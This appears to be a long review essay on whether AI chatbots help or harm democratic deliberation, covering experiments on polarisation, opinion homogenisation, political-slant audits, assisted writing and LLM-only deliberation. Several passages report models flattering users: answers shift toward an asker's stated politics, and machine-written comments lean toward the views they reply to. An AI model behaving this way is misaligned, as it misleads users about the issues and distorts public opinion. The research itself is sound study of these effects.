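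The researchers expected conversations that broke the usual link between party and opinion to reduce polarisation most. As the baseline, they used a conversation with someone who shared the participant's party and opinion, because most political talk is like that.

| Chatbot | Affective polarisation | Perceived distance between the parties on the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −9.6 |
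| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −4.6 |

Affective polarisation (on a scale from −100 to 100) and the perceived distance (0 to 100) both averaged nearly 50 before the conversations. People's own positions on the issue became neither more nor less extreme. A chatbot from the other party that disagreed also lowered affective polarisation by 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared among people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.

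The two unexpected conversations changed different feelings. People felt warmer towards the other party after talking with an opponent who agreed with them, and mostly felt cooler towards their own party after talking with a member who disagreed. Both changes count as a fall in affective polarisation because the measure subtracts one feeling from the other, but most people would hope only for the first. Only the conversation with an opponent who agreed clearly worked for Republicans.

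Nearly all of these effects had disappeared when 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again at least a month later. People also found the unexpected conversations less satisfying than the baseline. Because every participant talked about politics with a chatbot, the experiment can't show whether the unexpected conversations reduced hostility or the agreeable one increased it.

Using such chatbots outside an experiment could also mislead people about the other party. The chatbot agreed because the researchers had told it to, whether or not many real members of that party would. People often exaggerate how far apart the parties are, so seeing them as closer may correct a mistake, but it would give people a false impression on issues where the parties really are far apart. A deliberative partner could avoid this by quoting polls of the other party's voters.

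Opinions and hostility may also have moved in different directions on Reddit. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They measured how comments changed after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and subtracted the change after the same date a year earlier to allow for seasonal patterns.

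The researchers scored each comment's political slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its wording with speeches in Congress. For example, "gun violence" counts towards the liberal end and "illegal immigrants" towards the conservative end. After the release, comments by liberal-leaning users became about 0.003 more liberal, and those by conservative-leaning users about 0.003 more conservative. The shift is small on this scale, but the researchers calculate that it would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Scores for hostile and toxic language fell slightly on both sides.

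Wang and colleagues think sycophancy explains the sharper slant. Comments that looked machine-written tended to lean towards the view they were replying to. This made replies to allies more partisan and, to a lesser extent, replies to opponents more moderate. Slant increased mostly among people who posted less often, whose writing changed in ways that suggested they were using ChatGPT.

This is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the changes. The researchers couldn't see who used it, and their comparison assumes that the two winters would otherwise have been alike. But the second winter, unlike the first, began just after midterm elections. The researchers found no similar shift when they repeated the analysis with earlier dates, including one close to the midterms, which makes the elections a less likely explanation. Those tests can't rule out events after ChatGPT's release, such as a congressional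 committee's referral of Donald Trump for prosecution that December.

The study's method of detecting machine-written comments is also doubtful. The detector gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being written by a human, even though three of the study's four three-month periods came before ChatGPT existed. Many of the comments it flagged must have been written by people. This weakens the sycophancy explanation, which relies on the detector, but not the main results on slant and hostility.

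Wang and colleagues stress that they measured what people posted rather than what those people believed. The drop in hostility may also not reflect a change in feeling, since people can write politely about opponents they strongly dislike.

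## Whether chatbots make opinions alike

When a chatbot brings supporters and opponents of the bus tax closer together, both sides may have learned something relevant, or they may just have received the same answer from the same model. The gap shrinks in either case, so measuring it doesn't show which happened.

### Closer together or merely alike

Homogenisation is a loss of variety in opinions or reasons because many people draw on the same source. Some other changes can look like it in a survey:

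- People converge on shared evidence. Supporters expected the buses to carry 8,000 riders a day and opponents expected 1,000, and then both read a careful study that predicts 4,000. They would have moved just as far if they had read about it in different newspapers.
- The two sides compromise on a tax of a quarter of a cent. Everyone may still hold the opinion they started with.
- Opinion depolarises, in the sense that the average supporter and the average opponent move closer. People may still have as many different reasons as before.

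Opinions can also become more alike without anyone changing sides. Suppose 100 supporters of a transport policy have 30 different reasons for backing it. A nurse needs a bus at five in the morning, and a shopkeeper wants commuters to stop filling the parking spaces. Each supporter asks the same chatbot for help expressing their view, and afterwards most of them talk about congestion, emissions and fairness. Average support is unchanged, but most of the original reasons are no longer part of the public discussion. Each statement may still be better than what its author would have written alone, a possibility that *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) also raises about AI help with writing.

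Researchers often can't tell these changes apart in experiments. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some people reflected on policies such as facial recognition with an AI's guidance before discussing them in groups. The gap between the most extreme opinions in these groups shrank by 0.56 points during the discussion, compared with 0.37 and 0.45 points in the other two conditions. The researchers acknowledge that people could have changed their opinions after the AI's guidance because they weighed other perspectives or because the AI steered them.

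*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) raises the same difficulty. Participants in a five-by-five grid chose and revised statements on a polarising topic over eight rounds. Grids that were half human and half AI ended up less polarised than all-human or all-AI ones. The result is preliminary, and the people in the mixed grids may have found common ground or just adopted whatever statements the AIs kept supplying.

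Discussion among people gives a rough idea of what good convergence looks like. In the 2023 deliberative poll that Goyal and colleagues analysed, deliberators' opinions fell in variance by more than 10% on 45% of the questions, compared with 14% of the questions for the control group. The deliberators' changes also varied more from question to question. A chatbot that narrowed opinion by the same amount on every question, whatever the arguments, would look less like a good discussion.

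### The Financial Times analysis

The best-known argument that chatbots make people's opinions more alike is John Burn-Murdoch's analysis *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, 28 March 2026). He argues that some media, such as the printing press and TikTok, amplify radical voices, while others, such as radio and television, favour experts and elites. Chatbots seem to belong to the second group.

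To test this, Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of responses to policy and social questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). James Rosen-Birch, a critic of the analysis, describes the rest of the method in UnHerd (2026). LLMs simulated users, some of them with opinions taken from the survey, and discussed political subjects with the leading chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then estimated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of the original opinion (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%).

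All the chatbots nudged people away from the most extreme positions and towards moderate ones that experts tend to hold. Grok pushed people towards the centre-right, which moved most of them to the right but moved conservative hardliners towards the centre. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pushed about equally hard towards the centre-left. The pattern remained when the chatbots had information about a user's politics.

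The weighting makes convergence almost inevitable. Suppose a chatbot gives everyone an answer at 45 on a scale from 0 (most left-wing) to 100 (most right-wing). A user at 90 moves to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 45 = 81, and a user at 10 moves to 17, so the gap between them falls from 80 points to 64. If the chatbot is sycophantic and answers 65 to the first user and 25 to the second, they end up at 85 and 13, and the gap still falls to 72. The gap could grow only if the chatbot's two answers were further apart than the users' own positions. The analysis can therefore show which way each chatbot leans, and that its answers are less extreme than the views of the most extreme users, but it could hardly have found that chatbots polarise people.

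Rosen-Birch mainly objects that Burn-Murdoch didn't measure any real person's opinion. Burn-Murdoch cited the large persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues to support the weighting, but that study tested chatbots instructed to persuade. Rosen-Birch also says Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy, which seems unfair because the published results allow for it.

Experiments with people partly support the analysis. Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary chatbots closed about a fifth of the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions, which happens to match the weight the analysis assumed. Participants' guesses about what others would choose also moved 0.11 standard deviations closer together, so they apparently treated the chatbot as a guide to what others think. But most of these decisions had little to do with party politics. On political questions, Hewitt and colleagues found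 that ordinary chatbots hardly changed the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

The psychologists William Brady and Eli Finkel raise a different objection in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. They point out that the chatbots that reduced belief in conspiracy theories were built to challenge people, while a company that depends on advertising wants people to keep talking. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks its annualised advertising revenue exceeded $100 million. Brady and Finkel expect advertising to make chatbots more flattering and so more polarising, as the pursuit of attention did to social media.

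This worry about incentives is reasonable, but it is a prediction. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot wasn't built to challenge anyone, yet it still brought people's opinions closer together. They also found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024, although they tested the models directly and not the apps that carry advertising.

### How researchers measure political slant

If chatbots do make people's opinions more alike, it matters which opinions they move people towards. Political slant is a consistent lean in a model's answers towards one political side, and researchers measure it in several ways.

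The oldest method is to give the model a political questionnaire, such as the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place respondents on an economic and a social scale. Other researchers compare models with real parties. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that matches voters' answers to party positions, and found that models with more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) leaned further left. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) asked models to vote on motions and compared their votes with the parties' actual votes.

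Questionnaires usually place models on the left, but the result depends on details that shouldn't matter. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models with 300 versions of the Political Compass Test in 14 languages. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format considerably affected their scores.

A chatbot's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models questions from Pew's surveys and checked whether their answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. They repeated the test on the 500 questions that divided the parties most, adding one sentence, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

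| Who the model is told is asking | Questions on which its answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel think that models respond to an anonymous questionnaire as if it came from someone who wants left-leaning answers. When the models were asked to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. This would explain why the progressive asker made so little difference, though the models' answers were already so close to Democrats' that they had little room to move. Some of the shift to the right may be role-play, since people often begin a prompt with "As a..." when they want a model to play a part.

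*Framing the Narrative* (2026) found similar shifts in ten models on ten topics across three countries. The models' positions changed with politically loaded terms and assumptions in the question, even when users didn't state their politics.

Given these results, a model that leans left in a test won't necessarily push everyone to the left, because it may give conservatives conservative answers. Sycophancy therefore works against homogenisation, at least in the opinions a model expresses. A company that trained its chatbot to stop adjusting its answers to users' views would reduce one distortion but might expose all users to the same slant.

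Users also seldom ask models to answer questionnaires, and two alternatives come closer to ordinary use. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes how 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Both Democrats and Republicans thought that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, and according to Stanford's business school, they saw this slant in nearly every model on 18 of the 30 questions. They rated Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. However, these ratings only measure what readers notice. Readers may see an accurate answer as slanted if the facts favour one side, and they can't notice an argument that every model leaves out.

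AI companies prefer to test whether a model treats the two sides alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to defend the Democrats' healthcare policy and one to defend the Republicans'. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Using GPT-5 as the judge instead gave broadly similar results. Anthropic later reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5.

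A chatbot can score well on this test and still give one-sided answers. If it writes an excellent essay for the bus tax when a supporter asks and an equally good one against it when an opponent asks, it gets a perfect score for even-handedness, although each voter has seen only one side. Anthropic separately measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did so in only 46% of cases.

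OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports a test with about 500 questions, from neutral to emotionally charged. An LLM checked the answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage, opinions stated as the model's own, and language that inflames the user's position. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than OpenAI's earlier models. The company also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. Most answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a hundred were political, up to 1% of those could be biased.

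OpenAI found that charged liberal questions pulled its models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel found that models adapted far more to a conservative. Both findings could be right, because OpenAI's test checks for faults in how an answer treats the issue, while Törnberg and Schimmel's checks which party's voters the answer resembles. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

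### Different models, the same arguments

A model without slant can still reduce the variety of arguments people hear. If it gave every voter the same three arguments for the bus tax and the same three against, it would pass most tests of neutrality, but other arguments on either side might disappear from public debate.

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how varied LLMs' arguments are. They took 195 New York Times debates, each with several short essays by invited writers, and had models from five companies answer the same questions. Another LLM then picked out each essay's main argument and judged which arguments overlapped.

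An argument counted as unique if nobody else in the same group made substantially the same one. Overlap is more likely in a large group, so the researchers calculated how often an argument would be unique in a sample of at most five writers. For example, if two of nine writers make the same argument, a sample of five that includes one of them will leave out the other half the time, and the argument will then count as unique.

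By this measure, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models produced arguments for keeping up basic hygiene but giving up the neurotic pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made much the same argument. Others wrote about religious purification or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

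Asking the models for a range of answers helped, but a typical model still found only about half of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models found 98.1% of the arguments made by several people and 67.8% of those made by only one. The models also produced many arguments that none of the writers had used. These may be worth hearing, so they may partly offset the loss seen in the first comparison.

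The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and ordinary citizens. Editors invite people to a debate because they expect them to disagree, whereas five neighbours discussing cleanliness might repeat each other a lot. The models also wrote alone, so the study doesn't show what happens when people use them to develop their own views.

### What happens to people's own writing

Experiments on assisted writing come closer to answering that question. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an early one by Padmakumar and He. People who wrote argumentative essays with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, produced work that was more alike and less varied in content.

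Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 55 who could use GPT-4o mini however they liked, and about half of those let it write much of the essay. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people who had no LLM, and the content of their essays was much more alike. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them.

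People who used the LLM only for information or advice wrote essays about as varied as those written without one. This is encouraging for the use of chatbots as deliberative partners, which are supposed to leave the argument to the user. But people chose how much to use the LLM. Those with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been the most willing to let it write their essays, and might have written neutral ones anyway.

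Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test. They took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised after comments from an expert. Three small LLMs revised the same drafts with the same comments. The LLMs made larger changes than the students had, and mostly in the same direction rather than in many, even when told only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". An LLM correcting the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reversed the student's claim. The measure of similarity is also affected by style, so part of the common shift may just be a more formal tone.

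None of this shows that the writers' opinions changed, because researchers have to ask people what they think afterwards to find that out. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and what they said afterwards in a survey about social media.

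*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026) reports two further experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in which an AI assistant suggested ways to finish their sentences. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale. It adds that the shift occurred even in people who didn't accept the suggestions, and that warnings about bias made little difference.

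*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, so they felt they were expressing their own views. But the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw, and they spent their effort judging its suggestions. A voter might agree that bus taxes burden poor households, accept a sentence about it, and never write about a neighbour who can't drive.

In these experiments on attitudes, the researchers deliberately biased the assistant, so the results show what one company could do to its users' opinions more than what ordinary assistants are doing. A shift towards the assistant's side also doesn't always make opinions more alike. If everyone moved half a point in the same direction, the average would change but opinions would be as varied as before. Opinions become more alike if the people furthest from the assistant's position move the most.

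### When everyone asks the same adviser

An old argument for variety comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician. Suppose 101 voters have to decide whether the bus tax would reduce traffic, a question with a right answer. Each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. On average, about 40 will be wrong, but the majority is wrong only if at least 51 are. That rarely happens, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

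Now suppose all of them ask the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, and vote as it suggests. Every voter becomes more accurate, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time, because all 101 make the same mistakes. This can happen even if some voters don't follow the chatbot.

| Voters who follow the chatbot | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 87% |
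| 30 | 81% |
| 101 | 80% |

With 20 followers, a mistake by the chatbot puts 20 votes on the wrong side. The right side then needs 51 of the other 81 votes, but would get only about 49 on average. With 30 followers, the majority is almost always wrong when the chatbot is. Each voter still has a good reason to follow the chatbot, since doing so raises their own accuracy from 60% to 80%.

One reply is that a more accurate chatbot would solve the problem. A chatbot that was right 99% of the time would beat the majority of independent voters, which is right 98% of the time. Even a mediocre chatbot would greatly help voters who did worse than chance. If each voter were right 45% of the time, their majority would be right only 16% of the time. Real voters also aren't independent. They watch the same news and copy their friends, so their majority is right less than 98% of the time even without a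 chatbot, and a chatbot would lower its accuracy by less.

A chatbot could also help people without deciding for them, for example by asking good questions. If this raised each voter's accuracy from 60% to only 65%, but their mistakes stayed independent, the majority would be right 99.9% of the time. In this example, a small improvement in people's own judgment helps the group more than a large improvement from copying.

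Whether deliberative partners can achieve this depends on how independent their users' mistakes remain. Voters who hear the same three considerations before making up their own minds will tend to make the same mistakes. Using different chatbots may not make their mistakes much more independent, since the six models in DeliberationBench had very similar effects.

Condorcet's argument applies only to questions that have a right answer. Whether the bus tax is fair may not have one. If it doesn't, the harm of homogenisation is that some reasons are never heard. The nurse who needs a bus at five in the morning may be the only voter to mention that need, and the models in *Argument Collapse* were most likely to miss arguments that only one person had made.

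## Whether an AI can be a partner among citizens

Suppose engineers have fixed every fault that lets chatbots distort people's opinions, and everyone in a city can use one for free before voting on a sales tax to fund buses. The chatbot makes no mistakes about the tax, presents both sides equally well and flatters nobody. Every voter spends an hour with it, and the tax passes by 52% to 48%. A shopkeeper who voted no now has to add the tax to every sale, but none of the people who supported it asked the shopkeeper how it would affect the shop or explained why they thought the buses were worth it.

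Even if every voter had good reasons, one could object that something is missing:

1. Deliberation between citizens does more than improve their opinions. It helps make the decision legitimate, meaning that the people who lose have good reason to accept it.
2. It does this because citizens owe each other reasons for the laws they impose on each other, live under those laws, and can hold each other to what they say.
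3. Nobody owes a chatbot reasons. It doesn't pay the tax or suffer if the buses run empty, and the user can close it at any time.
4. So talking to a chatbot can't do the work of talking to fellow citizens.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute. The first two are less obvious, and the conclusion rules out less than it seems to.

### What deliberation adds to a vote

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, list six things that make democracy valuable:

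- Equality: everyone has an equal say over how the state uses its power.
- Authorisation: people control those who act on their behalf and can call them to account.
- Participation: taking part in politics is itself part of a good life.
- Conciliation: people with competing interests find compromises, and losers accept defeat.
- Transformation: people change what they want by engaging with each other.
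- Collective intelligence: many people together make better decisions.

They use the list to judge LLMs that summarise public comments, combine opinions, represent voters or moderate discussions, but it also applies to a private conversation partner. A perfect chatbot would serve collective intelligence well. It would have little effect on equality and authorisation, because those come from the vote. Studying the tax for an hour is a solitary form of participation. Other citizens seem hardest to replace in conciliation and transformation.

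On conciliation, Lazar and Manuali give a reason to weaken premise 1. They think losers accept defeat largely because the procedure is fair and easy to check, and a majority vote is both. In a large city, acceptance has to depend on the procedure because nobody can talk to more than a tiny fraction of the other voters. If a decision were legitimate only after every supporter had answered every opponent, no referendum would be legitimate. A more plausible premise is that the vote is the main reason losers accept the result, but they have more reason to accept it if they had a real chance to put their objections to the people who outvoted them.

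The objection is stronger when deliberation changes people's preferences. Suppose a voter's support for the tax falls from 80 to 60 on hearing that shoppers may drive to the next town to avoid it. A chatbot could make this argument as well as the shopkeeper could and change the voter's rating by the same amount, but the shopkeeper would never know. If the shopkeeper makes the argument, the shopkeeper learns that somebody listened, and may hear in return about the neighbour who can't drive. Lazar and Manuali think that changing one's preferences through this kind of exchange is valuable in itself, besides making compromise easier.

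They also suspect that people make concessions mainly when they meet in person and feel somewhat accountable to each other, but they acknowledge that some supporters of online deliberation disagree. If their suspicion is right, it counts against video calls between citizens as well as against chatbots.

### Standing behind one's words

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, supports something like premise 2 with Jürgen Habermas's theory that people who talk in order to understand each other implicitly claim that what they say is true, that it is right by norms they can justify to each other, and that they mean it. If the neighbour says, "I can't get to work without the bus, and the city should pay for it," listeners can check the timetable, dispute whether the city should pay, and notice whether the neighbour ever takes the bus. The neighbour can challenge them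 in the same ways.

Monti argues that a chatbot can produce the same sentence without any of these connections. It has no experience of the city, no place among the people whose norms are in dispute, and no conduct that could show whether it is sincere. It can change an answer when the user objects, but it can't revise the rules its developer has given it. Habermas held that people can justify a norm only by actually discussing it with each other, not by imagining the discussion. Monti concludes that when someone rethinks their values with a chatbot, they are ultimately doing it alone.

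Better explanations would help a little. If a chatbot could show which sources its claim about shoppers leaving town was based on, it would at least treat the voter as someone entitled to reasons. Monti thinks this would bring the exchange closer to a dialogue, but the chatbot still wouldn't be weighing the voter's reasons as a fellow member of the community.

Some of this argument depends on disputed views about what LLMs are, such as Monti's view that they have no inner states, but the objection doesn't need those views. Voters don't owe a visiting foreign transport expert a justification for a tax that the expert will never pay, even if the expert is experienced, sincere and would be embarrassed by a mistake. The same would be true of a chatbot with feelings, if the tax didn't affect it. A more capable model wouldn't solve the problem, because the chatbot's place in the city, rather than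 its intelligence, keeps it from being a fellow citizen. A law that made companies answer for their chatbots' false claims would add some accountability, but the chatbot still wouldn't share the consequences.

Monti also worries about how one-sided conversations affect people's language. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where an institution's ready-made, often simpler version of someone's values replaces their own rich or half-formed ones. A voter might start with a sense that a city should look after people who can't drive, and after many conversations with a chatbot think only about "cost per rider". Two people who talk regularly influence each other's vocabulary, but an individual user has little influence over the chatbot's. The worry applies even to a perfectly accurate and balanced chatbot, because it still has to choose its words. Monti supports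 it with philosophical argument rather than measurements, though the experiments on writing assistants make it more plausible.

### Preparing for a debate without joining it

Nobody objects to voters reading a book about transport policy before a public meeting, even though a book is not accountable to anyone, is unaffected by a sales tax and is even easier to close than a chatbot. Voters can also prepare by imagining what a shopkeeper would say. In a 2000 article, the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that this kind of inner deliberation can never literally replace deliberation with others, but that each can improve the other.

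In *Designing with Uncertainty*, Delacroix quotes Goodin and uses a similar idea to argue for chatbots. People's moral views often begin as vague feelings, and they need somewhere to explore these before defending them in public. Religious communities, unions and local associations used to provide such places, but many have declined, and social media rewards people for sounding certain. Delacroix thinks specially designed chatbots could offer a "transitional" space between private intuition and public debate. A voter who feels uneasy about the bus tax without knowing why could try out several explanations there without committing to any.

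The design depends on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. More information could settle how many people will ride the buses, but not what "fair" means, because the word has several reasonable interpretations. To keep the second kind of question open, Delacroix proposes showing users answers from several models trained on different data, without averaging them. One model might describe the tax as a burden on the poor and another as a shared investment, so the voter would see that each is an interpretation. This would also partly address Monti's worry about vocabulary. But the models in *Argument Collapse* came from five companies and still produced very similar arguments, so the training data would have to differ much more than it does now.

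Delacroix wants these chatbots to support face-to-face encounters, not replace them. The comparison with unions and religious communities shows why this is hard. Their members would remember the next week what someone had said and ask about it. A chatbot that fills the gap these groups left may prepare its users for public debate but replace the more personal discussions that used to come first.

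Whether the objections succeed therefore depends on how people use the chatbot. It can substitute for discussion with other citizens, help people rehearse for that discussion, or aid it as it happens, for example by translating or finding facts.

| Objection | Substitute | Rehearsal | Aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens owe reasons to each other, not to a chatbot | Succeeds | Fails if a discussion with people follows | Fails |
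| The chatbot doesn't live with the result | Succeeds | Fails if a discussion with people follows | Fails |
| Nobody can hold the chatbot to what it says | Succeeds | Succeeds in part, because users practise without social pressure | Succeeds in part, if people rely on its claims |
| The chatbot influences the user's language one-sidedly | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds in part, because other people also choose the words |

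Most of the proposals would use AI for rehearsal or as an aid. Willis's rehearsal room is the clearest example of rehearsal, and Enríquez and colleagues want AI to add to active citizenship without replacing it. Lazar and Manuali would keep LLMs out of formal decisions but see a role for them in helping citizens find information, understand official language and discover what others believe.

A chatbot can also turn from an aid into a substitute. In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers distinguishes tools that feed into democratic conflict from tools that replace it. Team Mirai, a new party that won 11 seats in Japan's 2026 lower house election, used a chatbot before the vote to explain its proposals. The chatbot received more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions, but the party still had to choose which concerns to represent, and voters could punish it for choosing badly.

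Wichers contrasts this with the Habermas Machine, whose designers decided in advance that the process should end in agreement, although Habermas himself accepted that deliberation might not end that way. People who lose a vote can campaign to reverse it, but in Wichers's words, "the losing side of an algorithm has no standing." That claim seems too strong for an experiment whose participants could criticise and vote on the machine's statements. The lack of standing would be a serious problem if a city adopted those statements as policy.

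Rehearsing with a chatbot also becomes a substitute for the real discussion if that discussion never happens. Someone could spend months practising what to say to the shopkeeper and never have the conversation.

### Would people lose patience with each other?

One reason the discussion might never happen is that the practice was too comfortable. A chatbot doesn't interrupt, lose its temper or get tired of explaining. Someone who gets used to this might find human opponents harder to bear. But practice could also make people less nervous about talking to opponents.

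DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, has published the most detailed account of what people might lose, *Deliberative Muscles & AI*. In it, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) describe seven capacities that they think weaken without exercise.

| Capacity | What it involves | An AI use that would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Examining one's own values | Inferring a person's position from demographic data |
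| Reasoning | Weighing evidence and expert claims | Supplying ready-made conclusions |
| Dialogue | Listening and giving reasons | Writing a person's contributions for them |
| Vulnerability | Sharing feelings and tolerating conflict | Softening harsh language before others read it |
| Collaboration | Reaching a shared judgment | Telling a group what it said |
| Imagination | Picturing alternatives | Asking a model what the future could look like |
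| Facilitation | Guiding a group fairly | Deciding who speaks and when |

They judge a tool by whether its users keep the capacity when the tool is gone, a test that comes from the scientist David Krakauer. People who have trained with an abacus, for example, can still do arithmetic without one. By this test, a chatbot that left its users less able to tolerate conflict would be harmful even if every conversation with it was excellent.

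Chwalisz and colleagues do see a place for rehearsal. In some Japanese assemblies, participants hear from an expert and then work alone with an app called Cartographer to figure out what they think and what they don't yet understand. The results appear on a screen at each table, and the group starts its discussion from there, so the rehearsal leads to a real discussion. One of the app's developers still worries about "ventriloquism with good UX", in which the software makes people's views coherent for them and they mistake the result for their own.

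Vulnerability is the capacity most relevant to the worry about patience. Chwalisz and colleagues suggest that there may be no use of AI that strengthens the part of vulnerability that comes from depending on other people. They admit that researchers haven't tested most of these tools and that their own judgments are largely predictions. They also write mainly about organised assemblies rather than people using a chatbot at home.

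*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiments. In one, researchers measured how much Democrats and Republicans wanted to avoid each other by offering 608 people a choice between talking about immigration for three minutes with someone from the other party and spending some time reflecting on their own death. They adjusted the reflection time until people found the two equally unpleasant. On average, three minutes with a real opponent was as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, while three minutes with an AI playing an opponent was as unpleasant as 5.06 minutes. People found the AI easier to face, which makes it attractive both as a rehearsal for talking with real opponents and as a substitute for doing so.

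In another experiment, 1,069 people chatted for five minutes with an AI that either played a typical member of the other party or discussed cats and dogs. They then chose between talking to a real member of the other party for three minutes and reflecting on death for three minutes. Of those who had talked with the AI opponent, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the control group (p = 0.025). This is evidence against the worry, since the practice made people slightly more willing to face a human opponent. But people made the choice straight after the chat. Within a week, Democrats in a separate experiment had lost most of the warmth they had gained towards Republicans.

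Practice with a chatbot can also affect a later discussion with a person. Of the 83 people in the experiment by Song and colleagues, those whose chatbot had consistently opposed them were the most likely to change their opinion when they later discussed the topic with another person. They seem to have been more open to persuasion, though the experiment had no group that prepared without a chatbot.

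Kim and colleagues' findings were less encouraging. People whose chatbot had disagreed with them were somewhat less willing to discuss politics in future with members of the party it had represented, whichever party that was. Any practice partner that challenges people, human or AI, may have this drawback.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to test a claim about habits. A proper test would randomly assign people to argue with a patient chatbot for several months, then measure how long they stay in a tense discussion with a person and whether they seek out another such discussion. Velez and colleagues kept voters using a chatbot for twelve weeks, so a study of this length is possible.

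### How well LLMs deliberate with each other

If LLMs could deliberate as well as people, some might be tempted to leave people out. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports how groups of five LLMs handled 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered, such as climate policy and healthcare. The models came from five companies and included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the best in late 2025. Most groups consisted of five copies of the same model. In two-thirds of the 1,980 runs, the LLMs discussed the topic for two rounds. In the rest, which served as a control, they answered the survey twice without discussing the topic.

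Flechtner used an automated score from 0 to 4 to rate the discussion, including whether speakers justified their claims and treated each other with respect. The Deliberative Reason Index measured whether members' policy choices matched their reasons. Flechtner also measured how far apart members' survey answers were.

To calculate the index, researchers ask each member to rate a list of considerations, such as "People who can't drive need a way to get to work", and to rank some policies. For every pair of members, they calculate the correlation between the two members' ratings and the correlation between their rankings, then take the gap between the two correlations. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap. If two voters' ratings correlate at 0.7 but their rankings at only 0.2, the gap is 0.5 and the index is 0. If discussion narrows the gap to 0.3, the index rises to 0.4. Opponents can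 still get a perfect score. If both correlations are −0.6, the gap is zero, because the voters disagree about policy to the same extent that they disagree about the reasons.

| Measure | People | Groups of LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Rise in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Average distance between members' answers before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
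| Change in that distance | −1.2 | +0.3 |

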